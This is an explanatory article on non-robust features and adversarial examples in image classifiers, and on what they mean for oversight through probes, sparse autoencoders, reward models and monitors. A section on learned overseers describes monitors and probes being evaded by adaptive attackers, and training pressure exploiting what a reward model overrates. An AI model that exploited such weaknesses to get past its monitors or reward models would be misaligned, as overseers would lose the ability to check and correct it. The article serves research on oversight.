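# Non-robust features and trust in interpretability and model-based oversight

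## Background: perturbations, explanations and learned overseers

A non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a trained model predict correctly, but that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can cancel or reverse. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail on slightly altered copies that look the same to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced many of these failures to patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see.

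Non-robust features matter for AI safety because one way to judge whether a model is safe is to identify which human concepts it represents and uses, which can be called concept-level oversight. This method may miss part of what determines a model's behaviour if the model also depends on patterns that match no human concept. Most of the direct evidence concerns image classifiers. The evidence is thinner and less direct for language models and for the networks that score and monitor them.

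### How a classifier learns

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. An image classifier turns that list into a score for each possible label. In between lie layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Developers set the parameters by training: they collect pictures with correct labels, measure how wrong the network's scores are with a formula (the loss), nudge every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many thousands of times. In symbols, ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

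min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where L is the loss on a picture x with label y, and E is the average over the data. Much of the research uses the same few public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (very small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a far larger collection of photographs).

Each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called its activations, to the next. A list of 500 activations is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and researchers often find that a direction in this space corresponds to something in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" broadly, to mean any function of the input that a model can compute and use, such as how "furry" an image looks. Inside a network, a feature is usually a direction in the activations. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest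 sum.

Training favours features that help predict the label, and the loss has no term for whether people can recognise them. Ears and tails therefore have no advantage over an equally predictive speckle that no one would notice.

### Small changes, large errors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a model's output without changing how a person would judge the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such perturbations by searching for changes that most increased a network's prediction error. These changes were hardly perceptible, and they could also fool a different network trained on a different part of the data.

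*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of how small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total then moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of values even though none changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007 the total moves by more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a shift of 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

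Random noise of the same size does far less, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. "Fragile" in this literature therefore means vulnerable to the worst change of a given size, which an attacker has to search for. A feature is robust if it still predicts the correct label after that change, and non-robust if it doesn't.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, or robust training, changes what the developers minimise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the new goal as

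min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is a perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. In practice each training step has two parts. An attack algorithm first alters the picture in small moves that raise the loss, pulling it back whenever it strays outside S. The developers then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, with its original label. If S allows no change at all, ordinary training returns, a point that the background section of *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) makes explicit. A non-robust feature becomes a liability under this regime, since the attacker can turn it against the correct label on every picture.

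The choice of S matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues meant it to capture which images look alike to people, but they used a cap on how far any pixel value may move, and they called for better notions of perceptual similarity. A common cap for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps out of 255. Such a cap is easy to compute but is only a rough model of human eyesight.

Defences against adversarial attacks have improved, but they still reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model of these classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under a standard battery of four attacks. On unaltered pictures it scored 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

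### What overseers use

Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen unit in the network responds strongly. An overseer hopes the finished image will show what the unit detects. Without constraints, the procedure produces noisy patterns that *Feature Visualization* (2017) relates to adversarial examples, so practitioners add constraints that favour more natural images.

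A probe is a small classifier trained to read a specific concept from a model's activations without altering the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, each measuring whether information about some factor is present there. A safety overseer might probe for deception or harmful intent.

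Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require a list of concepts in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers name a direction by examining the inputs that activate it most, or by altering it and observing how the model's output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the most ambitious hope for this work, which is to produce a complete list of a model's features, in terms people understand, that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

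A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score outputs. These judgements are often choices between two answers to the same question. Developers use the scores to train another model, hoping that a high score will stand in for human approval across far more answers than people have time to read.

A monitor checks another model's text, actions or activations for signs of trouble. Some monitors are language models with written instructions about what to flag. Others are probes, which take much less compute to run because they use activations the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that informed Google DeepMind's use of probes on its Gemini language models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

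Feature visualizations and SAEs give a person something to interpret, while reward models and monitors replace part of the person's judgement. Probes can be used for either purpose.

### Imperceptible, fragile, hard to name

Writing about non-robust features tends to conflate three properties of a pattern: people cannot perceive it, small changes destroy it, or no one can put it into words. Ilyas and colleagues call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans" in their abstract, but their formal definition requires only brittleness. The features may often be incomprehensible as well, though that needs its own evidence.

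The tests also differ. It takes an experiment on people to find out whether they can perceive a pattern. An attack algorithm can measure fragility without human observers, once someone has fixed the set of allowed changes. Whether a pattern has a name depends on the available vocabulary, and vocabularies grow. For example, a radiologist has words for shadows that a patient can see but cannot describe.

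A familiar face is hard to put into words but has neither of the other properties. People recognise a friend at a glance, even in a slightly distorted photograph, yet few could describe that friend well enough for a stranger to pick them out of a crowd.

Medical imaging provides an example of a pattern that is imperceptible to people but apparently robust. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which experts generally cannot do. On X-rays from outside the training data, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team added noise to the images, the models still scored 0.74 to 0.80, and after one kind of filtering they performed well on images with no discernible anatomy left. The researchers tested bone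 density, body-mass index, disease and other candidate explanations, but never identified the cue. The cue withstood these ordinary kinds of degradation, but the researchers did not search for the worst small perturbation, so it might still be fragile in the adversarial sense.

A pattern too faint to notice can also be one that people would recognise if it were clearer. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a perturbation from a single network looks like noise, but that averaging the perturbations from several networks for the same picture can reveal a recognisable shape, in one case a frog. Better instruments might help with such patterns, but they would help less with a pattern that nobody can name even when it is clearly visible.

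### The worry in five premises

The case against concept-level oversight can take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Trained models rely on predictive patterns that people cannot perceive.
2. An explanation in human concepts leaves those patterns out.
3. An overseer who relies on such an explanation therefore misses part of what drives the model's behaviour.
4. Overseers that are themselves trained networks share the weakness, and optimisation finds it.
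5. Only training that removes non-robust features repairs this.

Each premise can fail separately, and an objection to one often leaves the rest untouched.

The existence of adversarial examples does not by itself establish premise 1. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that come from flaws in the classifier and reflect no pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues themselves grant that the data may contain a useful non-robust pattern that some models don't learn.

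Premise 2 depends on what an explanation has to do. A faithful explanation describes what actually drives the model's output, and Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while models rely on non-robust features. But an explanation may also leave out familiar material because there is too much of it to take in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a small, hand-labelled diagram of a network's computation, which people can read but which may be incomplete, with a huge, automatically extracted one that may be faithful but unreadable. And if a pattern people had missed turns out to be a faint image of a frog, an explanation in human concepts can include it.

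Premise 3 is vulnerable because even a large omission may not matter to the overseer. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier of tissue images in the ordinary way and another adversarially, so that it relied mainly on robust features. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 88.55% for the ordinary classifier and 76.08% for the adversarially trained one. An explanation that missed features worth twelve points of accuracy would omit a lot, though the gap between two separately trained models is only an indirect measure of what the ordinary one uses. Safety overseers also have greater worries than accuracy on tissue types, and a non-robust feature that separates one tissue from another may have no counterpart in whatever leads a language model to deceive. An overseer who also tests behaviour directly may still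 catch what the explanation omitted.

Premise 4 combines a claim about weakness with a claim about pressure. Szegedy and colleagues found that one perturbation can fool two networks, which is a reason to expect shared weaknesses, at least among image classifiers. The pressure can come from a person trying to evade a monitor, or from a training run that pushes a model towards high reward scores and so favours whatever the reward model overrates, even if no one intends it. For language models, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. New probe designs largely fixed this but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These results show that learned overseers can fail, but not that non-robust features are the cause, since a probe may fail on long prompts merely because it was never trained on any.

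Premise 5 is the strongest claim of the five because of the word "only". Ilyas and colleagues make the broader claim that robust and interpretable models will require developers to build human priors into training, and adversarial training is one way to do that. Adversarial training also targets only fragile features. If the racial cue in X-rays is as robust as it appears, an adversarially trained model could keep using it, and people would be no better able to see it.

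Experiments also give reason for doubt. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by altering pictures heavily while keeping the classifier's original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model kept that label on every picture, while a separately trained network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of the most altered ones. A pilot with five people gave a similar result, though the sample was too small to settle much. Adversarial training gave no protection, which makes sense because it penalises a model for changing its label when a picture barely changes, but not for keeping the label when the picture has become coloured noise.

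## Evidence that models use features people cannot see

The argument against concept-level oversight starts from the premise that trained models rely on predictive patterns that people cannot perceive. Most of the evidence for this goes back to Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks on photographs whose labels look wrong to any person and found that the networks could still classify ordinary photographs. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on this work with the team's replies, and later papers have continued the dispute. All of the evidence concerns image models, nearly all of them classifiers.

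### What makes a feature useful or robust

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one over the data, which makes different features comparable. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

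E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so its average measures how well the feature tracks the label. The average is 1 if the feature always equals the label and 0 if the two are unrelated.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still tracks the label after the worst change an attacker can make:

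E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ is the set of allowed changes and plays the same role as S in the formula for adversarial training. The attacker knows the label and picks the most damaging change for each picture separately. A useful, non-robust feature scores clearly above zero on unaltered pictures but below zero under attack, which means that the attacked feature indicates the wrong class on average.

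Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on Δ, and a different Δ would change how some features are classified. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Ilyas and colleagues mostly limited the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 0.009 per value, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

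A small example shows how a classifier can come to depend on fragile features. Suppose each input consists of 101 numbers. One is a strong clue that equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other hundred are weak clues. Each equals 0.2 times the label plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The sign of a single weak clue matches the label only about 58% of the time. Averaging all hundred weak clues keeps the mean at 0.2 times the label but divides the standard deviation by the square root of 100, to 0.1. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A normal variable falls more than two standard deviations from its mean in a given direction only 2.3% of the time, so the sign of the average is right about 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong clue.

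Suppose an attacker shifts every number by 0.4 against the label. The mean of each weak clue goes from 0.2 to −0.2 times the label, so their average is now centered two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy drops to about 2.3%. When the strong clue is right, it moves from 1 to 0.6 or from −1 to −0.6. Its sign never changes, so its accuracy stays at 90%. Under the definitions, the strong clue scores 0.8 before the attack and 0.4 after it, while the rescaled average of the weak clues goes from 0.89 to −0.89. If the attacker could shift each number by at most 0.1, the average would still be right 84% of the time and would count as robust. If the limit were above 1, the strong clue would fail as well.

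Ordinary training searches for the best weighted sum of all 101 numbers, which is right about 98.8% of the time. This sum depends mainly on the weak clues, and the 0.4 attack cuts its accuracy to about 4%. A developer who expected that attack would do better to ignore the weak clues and accept 90% accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found something similar in real pictures, using the CIFAR-10 classes "truck" and "frog". The features studied were weighted sums of pixels. For such a feature, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty, which grows with the size of the allowed change and with how far the weights let small changes add up. Goh broke the pictures down into standard component patterns and found none that was both useful and fragile, but combining many fragile, nearly useless components produced a feature that was both.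 People may fail to notice non-robust features partly because the useful information may be spread thinly across many details instead of forming a single visible pattern.

The definitions have known weaknesses. Goh also showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, although its usefulness comes entirely from the robust part. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for every robust feature, it is possible to construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework allows Goh's mixtures but argue that their experiments rule them out, so the case for premise 1 depends on the experiments.

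### Training on wrong labels

The main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Alter the picture in 100 small moves, staying within the limit of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered picture with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored pictures, in the ordinary way.
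6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the stored pictures look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. Anyone who tried to learn the ten classes from them would be confused or misled.

The team chose target classes in two ways. With random relabelling, each picture got a class drawn at random, and the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. With next-class relabelling, each class took the label of the next class in the list, so all dogs were labelled "frog" and all cats "deer". The new network then classified 43.7% correctly. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% for random relabelling, 64.4% for next-class relabelling and 96.6% for normal training.

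Next-class relabelling gives the lower score but the stronger evidence. With random labels, visible features such as ears and snouts have almost no connection to the label, so they neither help nor hurt much. With next-class labels, every picture with a dog's shape is labelled "frog", so a network that learned this rule would call the dogs in the test set frogs. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned something that links the altered dog pictures to real frogs, and the perturbation was the only thing the team had added to them.

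To test how much the network had learned to match visible shapes to the wrong labels, Ilyas and colleagues scored it against the shifted labels, so that calling a dog a frog counted as correct. It got only 16.2%. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely fool such a network, so these perturbations should supply few non-robust features. The result reversed, with the new network scoring 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Without strong non-robust features to learn from, it learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

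On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after next-class relabelling, so familiarity with the usual test pictures doesn't explain the result either.

The experiment provides less direct evidence about human perception, because Ilyas and colleagues did not test viewers. They inferred from the small size of the changes and the look of the pictures that people cannot see the added signal. The inference is reasonable for perturbations this small, but it applies only to the signal at the strength used in the experiment.

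### Leaks from the first network

The new network might also have learned from visible features that the attack had strengthened slightly. The authors' reply on Distill gives a simple case. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature unrelated to the assigned label. The attack then moves it slightly towards the assigned class in every picture, and a network can learn from this small but consistent shift.

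In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much this could matter on CIFAR-10. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, all simple enough to prove robust, and used only those features to train a new linear classifier on the relabelled pictures. With random relabelling, the new classifier scored 23.5% on the normal test set. This is a minimum, since more complex robust features might leak more. It is consistent with a control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which random relabelling with perturbations from a robust network gave 25.2%. A good part of the 63.3% could therefore come from faint versions of visible features.

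After next-class relabelling, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The robust features were misleading, as intended, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for designing the next-class version.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training set. He then threw away every picture it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In another variant, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network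 trained on the mislabelled clothing classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, the transfer of what one network has learned to another through its outputs. A network's mistakes carry information about the features it uses. If it associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that mistake. Ilyas and colleagues, who gave this example, replied that they had claimed this kind of feature transfer all along. The transfer worked between networks of different designs, so the new network could not simply be copying the old one's parameters.

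Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of invisible features, since people can see a green background. The next-class experiment avoids this problem. Its labels follow a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the first network, so information from that network can enter the new training set only through the small perturbations.

### The same test on medical images

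Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment in 2026 on five sets of small medical images, including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound images and microscope pictures of tissue. They changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255 and chose target classes at random. All five networks trained only on the relabelled pictures scored well above chance. One network reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, on a set of tissue images called PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%. Another reached 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

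The team used only random target classes, so Goh's leakage objection applies, and some of this accuracy may come from faint traces of visible anatomy. A next-class version would have helped show how much. The result still extends the finding to images very different from photographs of animals and vehicles, and to medicine, where doctors may want to know what a prediction is based on.

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially to discourage them from using non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points, with the largest drop on PathMNIST. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60%.

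The order reversed when the team degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and contrast changes. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network then scored 24.89% on average and the adversarially trained one scored 45.78%. On OctMNIST, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90% respectively. The adversarially trained networks did better by 8 to 33 points on four of the five datasets, all except pneumonia. Non-robust features thus seem to help when new images resemble the training images and hurt when image quality changes.

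It is uncertain how far this applies to hospitals, because the team degraded the images artificially rather than comparing images from different clinics, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers also note that training on degraded images might have narrowed the gap.

### Features and bugs

Some adversarial perturbations carry no useful feature. Nakkiran made such perturbations by requiring the attack to push one network towards the target class while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, kept giving the correct answer. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255, this attack fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the original network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1% of the time.

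Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. A high score on the correct labels means the new network learned from the perturbations, and a high score on the shifted labels means it learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

| Perturbations in the training pictures | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
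|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network, limit on total change | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network, limit on total change | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, cap per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |
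| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, cap per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

New networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned almost nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran calls these perturbations bugs because they exploit flaws in one particular network. Networks trained on his ordinary attacks did learn something about the true classes, so the main finding held up. But when he capped the change to each pixel value, the new network learned the visible shapes better than the perturbations. He used larger perturbations and fewer steps than Ilyas and colleagues, so how much a network learns from each kind of cue seems to depend on details of the attack.

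A model can be vulnerable to small changes in its input even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white pictures with a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell them apart even if an attacker moves every pixel almost halfway from one colour to the other. A large network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a shift of 0.01.

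In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a model would not end its vulnerability. They also saw Nakkiran's data as support for their view. In their own experiments, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they fooled no other networks and other networks learned nothing from them.

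In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used this link to score attacks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the copies' predictions. For each successful attack, they compared the averaged predictions on the original and altered pictures using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They divided the result by the typical distance between predictions on unaltered pictures of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the alteration changed the copies' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, so the attack probably used features that all the networks share. A score near 0 means that the copies' predictions hardly changed, which suggests a bug in the attacked network.

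On CIFAR-10, the mix of bugs and shared features depended heavily on the size of the attack. With perturbations capped at 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 and looked like bugs. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Smaller perturbations thus suffice to exploit bugs, and ordinary attacks use shared features once larger perturbations are allowed.

The two kinds of attack also respond differently to other changes. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Nakkiran's kind did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually returned to the correct answer. The team then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It cut the share of likely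 bugs at 1 step from 64.3% to 27.8% but did not make the shared features more robust. An attacker needed to change pixel values by about 3 steps to manipulate those features with or without the method, compared with about 13 steps in an adversarially trained network. This supports the claim that fixing bugs leaves non-robust features in place.

The measurement assumes that networks trained on the same data learn similar features. It would count a useful pattern that only one network learned as a bug, and a flaw that all the networks shared as a feature. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs, and they describe bugs and features as the ends of a spectrum. Their replication of the relabelling experiments doesn't depend on this assumption. They obtained 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with next-class relabelling. Three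 separate teams have now found the main result, though the size of the next-class effect varies.

### Networks trained without labels

A pattern can help a classifier without being useful for much else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. They used three common methods: recognising altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches (masked image modelling) and removing added noise (diffusion). After training each network, they added a simple linear classifier to measure how well the network's features separated the classes.

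Li and colleagues used several learning methods to train networks on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one built to contain only the robust features of a supervised classifier and the other only its non-robust features. Contrastive learning kept 79% of the accuracy it reached on the original pictures when trained on the robust version, and 43% when trained on the non-robust version. The lowest result for the non-robust version across all the methods was 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, and that features should be called truly useful only if they help across several.

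That is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, which require only that a feature correlate with the label. An overseer has reason to care about the looser standard. If a classifier bases its decisions on a shortcut, the shortcut helps explain those decisions, whether or not other networks could use it.

The objection limits how far the evidence generalises. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer easily between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. They also extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks. New contrastive networks reached 60.02% accuracy on the features of a contrastive network, while supervised networks reached only 18.71% on the same data. Masked-image and diffusion networks reached only 22.19% and 31.08% on features extracted from networks of their own kind.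 Contrastive networks seem to have non-robust features of their own, but results from supervised classifiers are a poor guide to what those features are or how much they matter.

Li and colleagues also questioned a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, an unrelated picture was altered until it produced the same features as the training picture in an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the altered pictures got 21.85% of pictures right under an attack with a limit of 0.5, compared with 0% for a network trained normally on the original pictures. Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks and found accuracy of 18.93% with the same limit and 12.37% when each pixel value could change by at most 4 steps. They took this limited robustness as a sign that vulnerability does not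 come from the data alone.

Crawford and colleagues instead propose that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a picture that preserves robust features also preserves some non-robust ones. With a cap of 8 steps, their network trained on such filtered pictures got only 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If bugs were to blame, most successful attacks should have left the copies' predictions unchanged, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Most attacks still exploited shared features, so the new network had apparently found non-robust features again in data meant to exclude them.

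### How much classifiers depend on these features

For supervised image classifiers, the claim in premise 1 that such features exist is well supported. Networks can learn real classes from small perturbations even when every visible cue in the training data is paired with the wrong label, and no objection so far explains that result without such features. The evidence that people could never perceive these patterns is weaker, and it remains open whether the patterns are truly alien or come from interference between familiar features. Whether explanations in human terms must be unfaithful, as Ilyas and colleagues concluded, depends on how much of a model's behaviour these features account for.

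The relabelling scores measure how well a network can do with non-robust features when nothing else helps it, not how much an ordinary classifier relies on them. An ordinary classifier also has visible features, which carry much of the same information. The drop in accuracy from adversarial training is a closer measure, because it shows what a network loses when it has to manage mostly without non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found a drop of about 4 points on CIFAR-10, from 95.25% to 90.83%.

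Bunzel gives a broader estimate by comparing adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 points when the training attacks had a limit on the total change to an image, and by 7.6 points when they had a limit on the change to each pixel value. The average drop was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only two adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

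These accuracy losses are only a rough guide to how much a network depends on fragile features. Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training and may need more data, so some of the loss could come from robust features that the network failed to learn. Ilyas and colleagues also describe artificial data on which ordinary training produces a classifier that uses a fragile feature, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Removing that feature would not reduce the accuracy achievable on this data, but the ordinary classifier still depends on it.

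A network can therefore rely heavily on these features even if its accuracy would drop only slightly without them. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, an attack capped at 8 steps reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.7%, and nearly all the successful attacks worked through features that other networks shared. In almost every picture, those features outweighed everything a person would recognise. But an attacker can push a feature further than any natural photograph would, so these features probably influence everyday decisions less than this result suggests.

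## Whether the cause is alien features or overlapping familiar ones

Small perturbations to images can teach a classifier real classes or fool it, but their effect inside the network is less clear. They might strengthen alien features, which are patterns that match no human concept. Or they might act on familiar features, such as fur, wheels and grass, whose directions in the network's activations overlap, so that slight changes to many features add up to a large change in one.

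The difference matters for premise 2, the claim that explanations in human concepts leave out part of what a model uses. If networks depend on alien features, any dictionary of human concepts will be incomplete. If the cause is overlap between familiar features, every feature might match a human concept, and a better way of separating the features could still give a readable account of the model. That account would also have to include the overlaps, since attackers exploit them. Almost all of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from toy networks small enough to analyse completely.

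### How overlap causes interference

A layer with 500 activations can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents 2,000 features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions v, each multiplied by the strength a of that feature in the current input:

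h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. Because v_j has length 1, the result is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over every feature i other than j

The first term is the strength of feature j. The other terms are interference, and each is another feature's strength multiplied by its overlap with j. If all the directions were at right angles, the interference would be zero.

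Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from any one picture. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and four of them are present at strength 1. Those four add 0.4 to the target's readout. The network can subtract 0.5 from the readout and set any negative result to zero, which removes the interference but also weakens the real signal a little.

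An attacker can produce a combination that no ordinary picture contains. If the attacker nudges each of the 400 features by 0.02, the combined nudge has a length of √400 × 0.02 = 0.4 and moves the target by 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is enough to pass the threshold. A direct push of length 0.4 on the target would move it by only 0.4. The best attack of that length combines both methods and moves the target by about 0.89.

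The example assumes that the attacker can set feature strengths freely. A real attacker controls only the pixels, and the earlier layers determine how large a pixel change is needed to raise 400 features at once.

Interfering features may have nothing to do with the target label, unlike the hundred weak clues in the earlier example, which were each evidence about the correct label. An attack could raise the score for "frog" by slightly strengthening the features for brick, sky and lettering. The change to the image would look like noise even though each feature represents something familiar.

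Features can easily interfere with each other in large networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that the image classifier ResNet-18 scores the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) from 4,096 activations. The directions for these outputs must overlap, but that alone doesn't show that overlap is the main cause of the networks' errors.

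### Toy networks with adjustable overlap

Researchers don't know the true features of an ordinary trained network, so they can't measure the overlaps directly. In toy networks, they can, because they choose the features themselves. A common toy network compresses 100 numbers, each standing for one feature, into 20 activations and is trained to reconstruct all 100. When most of the numbers are zero on any given input, the network learns to represent more than 20 features in those 20 activations.

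Experiments with toy networks in 2022 first connected superposition to adversarial attacks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, under perturbations no longer than a tenth of the average input. This was only a correlation, and a network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to use, whether or not they overlap.

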